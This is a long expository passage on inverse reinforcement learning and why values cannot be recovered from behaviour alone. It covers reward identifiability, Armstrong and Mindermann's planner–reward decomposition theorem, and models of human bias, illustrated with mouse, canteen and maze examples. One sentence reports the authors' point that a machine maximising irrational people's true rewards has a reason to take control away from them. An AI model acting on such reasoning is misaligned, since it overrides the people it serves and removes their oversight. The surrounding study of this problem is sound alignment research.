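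This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged in every environment, because their adjustments depend on the state the system actually reaches. The table instead subtracts 9 for the push itself. If the 9 were subtracted only when the mouse arrived in the right chamber, there would be no penalty for pushing a jammed door, and the lopsided function would also predict 50%. While the door worked, every push led to an arrival, so the mouse's behaviour could not show whether the penalty was for pushing or for arriving.

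### Several environments, discount factors and deadlines

An observer could find out which prediction is right by filming the mouse after the door has jammed. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which can be removed by choosing suitable environments. They regard representational ambiguity as in some ways superficial. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of the result, if rewards depend only on the state, observing behaviour in suitably chosen environments determines the reward function except for its scale and an added constant.

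Amin and colleagues (2017) observe in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most earlier work inferred rewards from one fixed environment because it aimed to mimic good behaviour there. They wanted reward functions that would carry over to new tasks. They add that if there is only one task, the reward remains ambiguous even when a person acts together with the machine and can help it learn what the person wants.

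Cao and colleagues prove that a noisily rational system's policies in two environments can determine its reward function up to an added constant, if σ is known. The rewards must be the same in both environments, and the environments must differ sufficiently in their transition probabilities or discount factors.

The cage example shows how a second discount factor helps. Let v be the unknown difference in value between the right and the left chamber, and suppose a more impatient mouse, with γ = 0.5, has the same rewards as the first. The formulas above imply that its log odds of leaving the left chamber are −(0.9 − 0.5)v. If v is 0, this mouse also moves half the time, but if v is 10, it leaves the left chamber only 1.8% of the time. The observer can therefore calculate v from how often the mouse leaves the left chamber.

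Small differences between environments help little in practice. If the second mouse had a discount factor of 0.89, a v of 10 would lower its frequency of leaving only slightly, from 50% to 47.5%. An error of one percentage point in measuring that frequency would change the estimate of v by about 4.

A deadline can substitute for a second environment. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim et al., 2021) showed this for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with random transitions. Suppose the experiment ends at a known time, and nothing after that matters to the mouse. In the last minute, it has no reason to care where its action leads. Under the flat reward function it still moves half the time, whereas under the lopsided one it leaves the left chamber 0.01% of the time and the right chamber 99.99% of the time. Choices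 in the last minute therefore show how the rewards for actions in the same state compare, while earlier choices allow comparison between states.

For this to work, the rewards must not change over time, and the system must be able to reach every state in the same number of steps. If a worker alternates between day and night shifts whatever they do, an observer can add c to every reward on one shift and subtract c/γ from every reward on the next without affecting any decision.

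A complete policy would already contain the results of all these experiments, so for a noisily rational system it would determine nearly everything about the rewards, as long as the observer knows what the system believes. If the lopsided reward function is correct but the mouse does not know that the door has jammed, it will keep pushing half the time, and an observer who assumes that it knows will wrongly conclude that the flat function is correct.

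### Assuming part of the answer

Economists can rarely rebuild the environment, so they usually fix some of the unknowns by assumption. In the cage example, the mouse's policy supplies only two numbers for working out nine unknowns: four rewards, four probabilities for where the mouse thinks each action will take it, and a discount factor.

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. An observer can then measure those probabilities instead of inferring them from choices. Economists often assume a discount factor as well. For the mouse, this leaves four unknown rewards and two observed numbers. If the reward for one action in each state were known, the two numbers would determine the other two rewards.

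In the cage, this anchor action might be staying put. The central formula gives r(s, stay) = −0.693 + 0.1V(s). If the reward for staying is assumed to be −0.693 in both chambers, both have a value of 0 and the result is the flat function. If it is assumed to be 0.307 in the right chamber instead, that chamber has a value of 10 and the result is the lopsided function. An error of 1 in one assumed reward therefore causes errors of 9 in the reward for moving right and 10 in the reward for moving left, while the model still fits the policy perfectly. Rawat and Rust call the assumption about the anchor action's reward "far from innocuous".

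Some anchors are easier to defend than others, such as the assumption that a reader who quits a story receives nothing further from it. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) used this anchor to study people who read serialised fiction chapter by chapter. It let them separate readers' enjoyment of a chapter from their hope that later ones would be better. A publisher needs to know both when deciding which chapters to give away.

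If the rewards are known, the same reasoning can recover beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players serve to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, they could estimate how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances of winning.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

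Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between using inferred rewards to imitate someone and using them to understand what that person wants. Inferred rewards can differ from the true ones and still help with imitation, but understanding what the person wants requires the true rewards.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turned this idea into a test. Take all the reward functions that would produce the same data. If they all give the same answer to the question at hand, the ambiguity does no harm. The paper works out how much various kinds of data leave open, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how rewards produce them:

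| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| A policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, and redistribution among next states |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events | Rescaling, potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for steps that the system can never take |
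| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |

Redistribution arises when an action has several possible outcomes and the reward depends on which one occurs. Suppose a lever opens a warm nest or a cold nest with equal probability. Rewards of 2 for the warm nest and 0 for the cold one average 1, as do rewards of 0 for the warm nest and 2 for the cold one, so both explain equally well how often the mouse presses the lever.

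An observer can find the best policy for the same environment even though a noisily rational policy leaves the reward function ambiguous. Under both the flat and the lopsided function, nothing the mouse can do in its cage is better than anything else. The observer can also predict the effects of some changes. If the mouse received an extra reward of 1 each time it went out of the left chamber, it would go out 63% of the time under either function, because the door still leads to the same place. In economics, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) likewise found important classes of predictions that hold even though the data do not determine the rewards.

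Changes to where actions lead are much more dangerous. Suppose the warm nest now opens 60% of the time. Rewards of 496 for the warm nest and −494 for the cold one averaged 1 before the change, just as 2 and 0 did, but they average 100 after it. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change even slightly, then for any average reward one picks, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that average in the new environment. The proof relies on letting rewards depend on the next state. The mouse's behaviour does not rule out 496 and −494, though an observer should probably dismiss them as absurd.

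In simulations by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), a four-legged robot trained with an imitation method failed completely after the researchers disabled two of its legs, because the method's reward signal depended on how the robot's body had worked during training. The researchers' own method fits a reward and a shaping term separately and keeps only the reward. With that reward, the disabled robot learned to crawl. They proved that their method recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment has no randomness and rewards depend only on the state. Rawat and Rust point out that people's rewards in economic settings usually also depend on what they do.

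### Comparisons as evidence

Of the kinds of data in the table, noisy comparisons, in which a person sees two stretches of behaviour and says which is better, leave the least ambiguity about the reward function. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the stretches. If a noisy judge prefers one stretch to its alternative 60% of the time and another to its alternative 95% of the time, those frequencies also show that the second is better by a wider margin. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing every pair many times.

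How much can be recovered also depends on which pairs of behaviour the judge sees. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) studies comparisons between stretches of equal length, which are common in practice. Adding the same number to the reward for every step does not affect these comparisons, but it can reverse what the system should do. For example, a robot that loses 1 for every step until it reaches its goal should hurry, but if 2 is added to every step, the robot gains 1 each time and should never arrive.

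Knox and colleagues also question whether people judge by adding up rewards. A car heading for a wall may have a higher total reward so far than one that escaped with a scrape, but most people would prefer the escape. They propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best available one. If people do judge this way, unlimited comparisons identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. The paper shows several cases in which comparisons do not guarantee this if people add up rewards instead.

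### Current applications

The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to fit a 360-million-parameter model of how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. Recommending routes is a forgiving use, since a turn leads to the same street for the person receiving the advice as it did for the travellers in the data. Rawat and Rust similarly explain the success of a model of routes in Shanghai by noting that where each road leads is certain, and that the aim was to match observed trips rather than predict behaviour after a change.

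They expect more trouble when the environment changes. A self-driving car whose rewards were inferred from driving in city traffic may drive badly in the countryside if its designers have not distinguished drivers' preferences from how city traffic responds to drivers. They also report that Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee, Sudhir and Wang each estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group would behave. This is good evidence for the assumptions behind those models, though only for changes like the one in the experiment.

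Rawat and Rust conclude that nobody can identify rewards and beliefs from behaviour without strong prior assumptions, which are hard to verify. They doubt one of these assumptions, rationality. They note that the program AlphaZero beats every human at chess, so people evidently do not optimise perfectly. They find little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited abilities, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs.

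In the canteen, the customer picks salad over cake 80% of the time when ordering a day ahead and 30% of the time at the counter. Under noisy rationality with σ = 1, this implies that salad is worth log(80/20) = 1.39 more than cake when the customer orders ahead, and log(70/30) = 0.85 less at the counter. Because the model attributes every difference in frequency to a difference in value, it implies that the customer's tastes changed and cannot explain the choices at the counter as lapses.

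## Why do mistakes make the values unrecoverable from behaviour alone?

Noisy rationality fixes the planner in advance. An observer could instead infer both the planner and the rewards from the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that without assumptions about the planner, every reward function fits the complete policy, and a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the absurd ones.

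### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward function R, with rewards between −1 and 1. The planner turns the reward function into the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. It assigns a policy to every possible reward function, not only the person's own. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly and only has to find the right pair. The policies are deterministic for convenience, so the lunch example here uses only the customer's most common choice in each situation, which is salad when ordering a day ahead and cake at the counter.

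The first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. If someone claims that the customer most wants to avoid both salad and cake, we cannot refute them from the policy alone, because some planner turns that wish into exactly these lunches.

Excluding planners that ignore their input, on the grounds that they are not really planning, does not help. A planner could be perfectly rational for every reward function except R, for which it outputs π. This planner responds to rewards almost everywhere, and R still fits the behaviour.

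Assigning probabilities does not help either, unless the observer already thinks some planners are more likely than others. Suppose the customer has one of four reward functions, depending on which dish they prefer when ordering ahead and which at the counter. A planner assigns one of four possible policies to each reward function, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. Whichever policy the observer sees, exactly 64 planners produce it from each reward function. An observer who initially thinks all 256 planners are equally likely, whatever the customer's tastes, therefore learns nothing about those tastes from what the customer orders.

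The theorem also shows that any planner that can produce π does so under some reward function. Behaviour can therefore rule out a planner only if no reward function would make the planner produce that behaviour.

Observing an optimal or noisily rational system in more environments can remove much of the ambiguity about its values. It need not do so when we don't know what mistakes the system makes. The system's policy π may already cover every environment, and a planner that outputs π whatever the system's values are would still reproduce all of its behaviour.

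### Three degenerate decompositions

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three decompositions that fit any policy and that nobody would accept as an account of a person. For the customer's majority choices they are:

| Decomposition | What the planner does | Reward for salad ahead | Reward for cake ahead | Reward for salad at the counter | Reward for cake at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
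| Indifferent | Picks salad ahead and cake at the counter, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the indifferent decomposition, the customer wants nothing, so nobody can help or harm them. In the greedy decomposition, the customer wants to do exactly what they do, so they never make a mistake. In the anti-greedy decomposition, every choice the customer makes is a mistake, so a helper should reverse all of them.

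The anti-greedy decomposition is the greedy one with both the planner and the reward function negated. The negated planner, −p, maps each reward function R to the policy that p produces for −R, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Negating the reward function as well restores the original policy, because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. This works for any decomposition, including sensible ones.

For example, a crude version of the temptation reading gives salad a reward of 1 and cake a reward of 0. Its planner picks the better dish when ordering ahead and the worse one at the counter. Negating both the reward and the planner gives salad −1 and leaves cake at 0, and the planner then picks the worse dish when ordering ahead and the better one at the counter. In this version the customer always wants cake but orders salad in advance, as in the reading where the advance order is a flattering self-report. The two readings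 differ only in the signs of the reward and the planner, but they imply opposite treatment of the customer.

### How badly a helper can do

The regret of a helper's policy under a reward function R is the total reward the best policy would earn minus the total the helper's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017), which studies machines that observe a distorted version of their true rewards. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

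Let R be the reward function with the largest gap, D, between the total rewards of its best and worst policies. If the helper's total reward under R is x below the best policy's, its regret is x, and its total is D − x above the worst policy's. Under −R the worst policy becomes the best, so the helper's regret is D − x. The two regrets add up to D, so at least one of them must be D/2 or more.

Suppose a helper chooses the customer's next two lunches, and each dish is worth either 1 or −1. Totals range from −2 to 2, so the largest possible regret is 4. A helper who serves salad twice has no regret if the customer loves salad and hates cake, but a regret of 4 if the reverse is true. Every other fixed menu also risks a regret of 4, because on both days the customer might hate the dish served and love the other. Tossing a coin for each lunch gives an expected total of 0, so the expected regret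 is at most 2. No helper can guarantee a lower expected regret than this one, which ignores the customer's behaviour.

NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper in 2018, published the reviews alongside it, and one reviewer saw little novelty in this part. The reviewer argued that an unknown planner distorts behaviour much as an unknown fault distorts the rewards in the work of Everitt and colleagues, so the theorem carries over easily. The reviewer advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasise their result about simplicity instead.

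### The gap between "is" and "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann regard their first result as an instance of a problem from moral philosophy. David Hume argued that statements about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further premise. In their result, behaviour corresponds to the "is" and the reward function to the "ought".

The comparison fits the way extraction sorts actions into successes and mistakes. To call the cake a mistake, the observer needs a standard, and a list of lunches does not contain one. The comparison fits less well if wanting salad is a psychological fact, like having a headache. The missing premise would then be a theory of how wants cause behaviour, and the task would be like inferring a hidden cause from its effects. A moral premise would come in only when someone decided that the customer should get what they want.

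### Simplicity and the degenerate decompositions

No-free-lunch theorems like this one rarely obstruct work in machine learning. Without assumptions about the world, no method of learning or searching is better than any other, so researchers assume that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. This assumption, known as Occam's razor, leads someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 to expect 10, although infinitely many rules continue the list differently. An observer might hope that it also picks out the right decomposition.

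To test that hope, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a complete description of an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because a program has to contain nearly all of them. A common way to turn this measure into a probability is to halve an explanation's probability for each extra bit in its program.

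Given the simplest decomposition (p, R) of a policy π, a program needs only a few more lines to compute π by applying p to R. A few more lines build a planner that always outputs π, and the zero reward function takes almost no space. That planner and the zero reward function form the indifferent decomposition, which is therefore longer than the simplest one by at most some constant c.

The greedy decomposition also needs only two short additions, a reward of 1 for whatever π does and a search for the action with the highest reward. Adding two minus signs turns it into the anti-greedy decomposition. If the simplest decomposition took 1,000,000 bits and the additions took 200, each of the three degenerate decompositions would take at most 1,000,200 bits.

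The same reasoning applies to the right decomposition, (p, R), and its opposite, (−p, −R). Adding two minus signs turns either one into the other, so their lengths differ by at most c bits. Simplicity therefore gives hardly any reason to favour a person's actual values over their exact reverse.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results. They only conjecture that the degenerate decompositions are simpler than the reasonable one, meaning the one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They support this conjecture with informal arguments, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

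### Is the reasonable decomposition more complex?

One argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable decomposition must contain a lot of detail. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To treat this as a bias, a decomposition must specify how strong the effect is for each person and product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

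Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that much of this detail is missing from the policy, because judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a set of choices between lotteries in which many people violate the independence condition of expected-utility theory. Their participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A decomposition would therefore contain information about the culture, personality and recent experiences of whoever made it.

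Finally, people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure for inferring values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign, though not a proof, that none exists.

These arguments do not rule out the reasonable decomposition being the shortest description of a person's policy. The policy is enormously complex, so even its shortest description could be very complex. If wants and biases produce the behaviour, a program that models them might be the shortest way to generate it. The indifferent decomposition would then have to contain that program to obtain π, and would be slightly longer than the reasonable one.

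Armstrong replied to this objection with an argument about information. A reasonable decomposition generates both the policy and the size of the person's mistake in every situation, which is also complicated. In the degenerate decompositions, the mistakes are trivial to describe because the person is either never wrong or always equally wrong. He compared the two cases to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two different pictures is usually larger than one that unpacks into only the first, unless a short recipe produces the second picture from the first. He admitted that a short recipe for computing people's mistakes from their behaviour might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that none does.

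That evidence is weak, because nobody has had a complete human policy to try such recipes on. The conjecture remains open. A NIPS reviewer called a corresponding assumption in the submitted draft strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after reading the authors' response.

But refuting the conjecture would not help an observer much. The reasonable decomposition might be the simplest by only a few bits, and changing the programming language could reverse a difference that small. The decomposition's negative would also still be about as simple.

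### Whether the argument proves too much

Similar reasoning seems to undermine physics. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions, and this pair also has degenerate versions. One could leave the initial conditions empty and posit a single law that lists everything that ever happens, or swap the labels "positive" and "negative" for electric charge throughout physics. If simplicity cannot exclude such constructions, its success in science is hard to explain.

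Part of the answer is that swapping the signs does not matter in physics, because both versions make the same predictions and physicists usually need only predictions. It does matter in the canteen, where the signs determine whether the helper serves salad or cake.

Physicists need to separate laws from initial conditions when they ask what would have happened if things had started differently. They can often set up different conditions and observe the same laws. An observer of a person, however, sees the planner applied to only one reward function. Paying the customer to choose salad does not provide a second one, because the customer's response to the payment is part of the policy that the original reward function has to explain.

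### Programming languages and other measures of simplicity

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the temptation reading and every other decomposition takes millions of symbols. An object's complexities in any two languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages, but that length can be arbitrarily large.

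Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations be short, such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but this requirement is mild. Whoever designed the language in which 0 means temptation would already have to know the answer.

The degenerate decompositions survive several other measures of simplicity:

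- Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself.
- Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent decomposition, whose reward function is zero.
- Penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy and anti-greedy decompositions.
- Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three, but allows mixtures, such as an indifferent planner for some situations and a greedy one for the rest.

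Rohin Shah, introducing a post by Armstrong about the same result, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It does not clearly extend to regularisation, the methods used in practice to discourage complicated models in machine learning. Shah still thinks the argument suggests that regularisation would fail too.

### Fitting an agent to the data

Christiano had discussed the same difficulty in an earlier online exchange. A commenter thought that about a hundred lines of mathematics could solve the easy goal inference problem, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of human behaviour. The commenter wanted to write a general model of an agent that leaves the utility function unspecified, then search for the simplest version that reproduced the table.

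Christiano replied that the "utility function" could instead use a complete model of the person to predict the next action and then reward that action, which is the greedy decomposition. The commenter's equations allowed another failure, in which the reward is 1 everywhere and the agent's model of the world contains everything else.

The commenter then suggested learning the model of the world separately, from data in which nobody acts, and limiting its size to that of the human cortex. These additions may help, but they are assumptions about how people work. The commenter came to think the approach might require reverse engineering the brain.

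Christiano agreed that inferring the aim of an Atari game from an expert's play could probably work better than just imitating the expert. But he argued that, to infer that some of the expert's moves were mistakes, the method would have to give much less weight to fitting the data than to keeping the reward simple.

Suppose we model a player as wanting points and assign a recurring blunder a probability of 1/8. The model then incurs a 3-bit penalty each time the blunder occurs. Adding a special clause to the reward function that makes the blunder desirable might incur a penalty of 1,000 bits, but only once. After 334 blunders, the repeated penalties exceed the penalty for the clause, so the method infers that the player wanted to blunder. The more often people repeat a mistake, the more strongly such a method favours treating it as a goal.

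### How people infer each other's values

People work out what others want all the time, and those others often confirm it, which looks like a counterexample to the theorem. Armstrong accepts that people can do this and proposes that they can because evolution has given them similar "empathy modules", which turn observed behaviour into judgements about what someone wants, and matching modules that turn these judgements into predictions. Two observers then reach similar conclusions about a third person, who reaches a similar conclusion about themselves.

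On this account, people agree because they share an assumption that they did not learn from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. These assumptions concern what counts as a value or a mistake, and no observation of behaviour could establish them. Successful predictions do not establish them either, since the negated decomposition predicts the same behaviour.

Some people would say the shared assumption is true. Armstrong sees little practical disagreement here, since both sides accept that the conclusion depends on it. He is more concerned about where the assumption stops holding. Empathy differs somewhat between cultures and evolved for ordinary people in ordinary situations, so it may fail for minds or circumstances that advanced AI could create.

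Programmers can also build their own empathy into a system without noticing. Suppose they train a program to detect clickbait, meaning headlines that people click on although they do not want to read the article. The programmers choose the examples and adjust the program until its results look right. Every example relies on their judgement of what readers really want, though they may think of this work as debugging.

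### Evolution and the meaning of "value"

If evolution produced this shared sense of what people want, we might also be able to learn from evolution what they really want. Armstrong's post describes a simple machine that starts by pressing one button and changes to the other each time an outsider presses a switch. Perhaps the machine wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides its will. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or perhaps the switch changes what it enjoys.

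One commenter argued that biology could decide between these readings for a living creature. If the switch lowers the creature's evolutionary fitness, it has damaged the creature, and the behaviour before the switch shows what the creature wants. This rule is usable, but it equates wants with reproductive success, so it would count contraception by people who want no children as a malfunction. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a related proposal, that biases are efficient uses of limited thinking time in the environments where people evolved. They object that it assumes human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they consider certainly false.

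An observer who assumes that people are always rational will conclude that buyers who fell for a manipulative advertisement wanted the product. Without that assumption, the observer can decompose their behaviour differently, keeping their reward function fixed and treating the purchase as a mistake. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that if people are irrational, a machine that maximises their true reward function has a reason to take control away from them.

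Another critic objected that the formalism does not connect the word "value" to anything observable, so it is unsurprising that observations cannot determine values. The same reasoning would prove that computers have no files, since files do not appear in a complete physical description of a hard disk. People avoid this conclusion by adding a rough definition, for instance that files are what the file viewer shows. The critic proposed a similar definition of values, under which a person's actual behaviour serves their values better than most of the alternatives would.

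This criticism is fair about what the theorem means, since the theorem does not show that people have no values. But the proposed definition is also a normative assumption, and it can give questionable answers. Applied to the customer's two majority choices alone, it rules out both the temptation reading and the flattering self-report, because under either one the customer gets the better dish at only one of two lunches, and two of the three alternative policies would do at least as well. It allows only a reading in which the customer makes no mistakes. The definition might work better on a whole life, in which most choices are sensible, but someone would still have to decide which alternatives to count.

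### How much one has to assume

A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that a few obvious facts might be enough. That morning, the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves. Anyone who accepts that this was sensible can reject both the zero reward function and the anti-rational decomposition.

Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to reject, but replied that a vast number of others would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that by the time enough examples had excluded them all, the programmers would have specified the right reward function by hand. The reader thought that each example excludes large groups of bad reward functions at once, and proposed a scoring rule. The rule would favour reward functions that rate people's actual choices above the ones they avoided, and would penalise complexity.

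Without the penalties, the greedy decomposition would get a perfect score under this rule. The weight of the penalties therefore determines how much of a person's behaviour counts as a mistake, and we cannot infer the right weight from the behaviour. Neither side had a test for how many examples would be enough.

Armstrong thinks the assumptions need not be as complicated as the values they help to find. For example, a rule might search an agent's program for one component that assigns numbers to histories and another that uses those numbers to choose actions, then label the first component the reward function. This rule fits in a sentence even if the component it finds is enormous. But it would find no such component in a human brain, and would return a reward of zero. A rule for people would need to include more about how people work, and nobody knows how much.

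Armstrong illustrates the risk of assuming too little with a story about an alien who studies humans. Her own kind are sincere when they speak in public and with strong emotion, so she assumes the same of humans and finds plenty of support. For example, humans obey the powerful people they praise in public and mock in private, so she concludes that the praise is sincere.

If humans calmly take her aside to explain her mistake, she discounts what they tell her because she considers calm private speech insincere. If they then stage an emotional public correction, it looks forced, and she learns to discount that too.

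One reader objected that a careful alien would be much less certain of her theory. Armstrong agreed that she might be overconfident, but pointed out that she could predict human behaviour very well, so nothing she observed would have to make her less confident. He accepted that a few well-chosen assumptions and a great deal of observation might be enough for her to understand humans, but suspected that both she and an AI system in her position would need stronger assumptions than one would expect.

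## Which assumptions about mistakes make inference possible, and how well do they work?

Suppose the canteen manager wants a single number for how much the customer values salad over cake. Noisy rationality with σ = 1 gives 1.39 for choices made a day ahead and −0.85 for choices made at the counter. Pooling equal numbers of each gives 0.20, which predicts salad 55% of the time and fits neither kind of choice.

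The manager can repair the fit by adding a term for a bias. Perhaps the sight of cake adds 2.23 to its pull at the counter, or perhaps the wish to look sensible adds 2.23 to salad a day ahead:

| Assumption | Value of salad minus cake | Bias towards salad a day ahead | Bias towards salad at the counter | Salad a day ahead | Salad at the counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | +0.20 | 0 | 0 | 55% | 55% |
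| Temptation | +1.39 | 0 | −2.23 | 80% | 30% |
| Self-image | −0.85 | +2.23 | 0 | 80% | 30% |
| Some of each | 0 | +1.39 | −0.85 | 80% | 30% |

A hundred lunches, half of each kind, would be enough to reject the assumption of no bias. If the customer chose at exactly the usual rates, those choices would be over half a million times as likely under any of the other three assumptions as under that one. But they would be equally likely under all three, however many lunches the manager recorded. To tell whether the customer prefers salad, prefers cake or is indifferent, the manager has to assume something about the customer's mistakes.

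### Writing the bias into the model

One approach is to name the bias in advance. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, wrote a range of known biases as changes to the Bellman equation, by which an ideal planner weighs immediate rewards against later ones and picks the best action. Each bias alters one part of this calculation:

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Noisy choice | The person usually, but not always, takes the best action |
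| Illusion of control | The likeliest outcome seems even likelier than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good outcomes, or bad ones, seem likelier than they are |
| Prospect bias | Losses can weigh more than gains, and doubling an amount less than doubles its effect |
| Duration neglect | The most intense moment of an experience counts instead of the total |
| Myopia | Later rewards count for too little, or for nothing beyond some horizon |
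| Hyperbolic discounting | Rewards lose value quickly over the first stretch of delay and slowly after that |

Hyperbolic discounting can explain the customer's reversal, which a constant discount factor cannot. A common version multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose cake brings more pleasure than salad at lunch but more discomfort one step later, where a step is half a day. With k = 1, only an extra pleasure of 10.9 and an extra discomfort of 20.0 produce the customer's two rates. Without discounting, these values make salad better by about 9.2. Fitting the same rates with k = 2 makes the gap 12.8, compared with 1.39 in the simpler temptation model.

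All these models imply that the customer prefers salad to cake, but the largest estimated gap between the two is nine times the smallest. The size of the gap matters when someone weighs the preference against something else, such as price. The models agree on salad because of how they were built. None of them has a term for ordering salad to make a good impression, so none can imply that the customer prefers cake.

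A broader model can leave the kind of bias open. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers people's preferences, beliefs and biases together from the routes they take through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to an identical shop nearer her starting point, so neither preference explains her route well unless something went wrong on the way.

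Hyperbolic discounting could explain why Alice chooses the doughnut shop over the café. She prefers the café from a distance, but near the doughnut shop the immediate pleasure matters more to her. Evans and colleagues call her naive because she plans as if her future self will weigh things as she does now. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

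The program assigns probabilities to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, giving more to those that make the observed route more likely. From Alice's route, it infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café only slightly more than the doughnuts, or she would have walked past them. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

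In one example, a person eats doughnuts twice and takes the detour to the café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A version that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people about the same three lunches, and 54% said that the person preferred the café. This is too close to an even split to show what most people would say, but it shows that many people do not simply assume that the more frequent choice is the preferred one. In another test, 120 people who had already seen the walker choose the café twice rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. They rated yielding to temptation and avoiding temptation highest. Another 71 people, who had not seen those earlier choices, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and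 simple preferences more often than temptation.

These experiments measure whether the program agrees with human observers. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard as a priority for further work. Without one, the program can at best reproduce the assumptions people share about each other.

### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a program could learn the demonstrator's planner instead of assuming particular biases. Every reward function fits every policy under some planner, so the method still needed assumptions. It assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. One version also assumed that the demonstrator is close to optimal, while another received the true rewards for some tasks.

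Each task was a random 14-by-14 maze in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. The twelve simulated demonstrators were an optimal one, five with biases such as myopia or overconfidence, and a noisy version of each of these six. A neural network planner turned a maze and its rewards into a policy.

In the version with known rewards, the researchers trained this network on 7,000 demonstrations, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained 1,000 more. In the version without them, they first trained the network to plan optimally, and then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. They scored each method by how much true reward someone would collect by planning perfectly with the inferred rewards:

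| Method | Share of the possible reward, averaged over demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume that the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner and the rewards together from scratch | 2.6% |

Learning from scratch gave almost useless rewards but the best predictions of what the demonstrators would do in new mazes. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of moves correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. A researcher who chose a method by its predictions would therefore have picked the one that was worst at inferring rewards. The rewards learned from scratch scored the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the network had stored everything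 it learned in the planner and nothing in the rewards, as in the indifferent decomposition.
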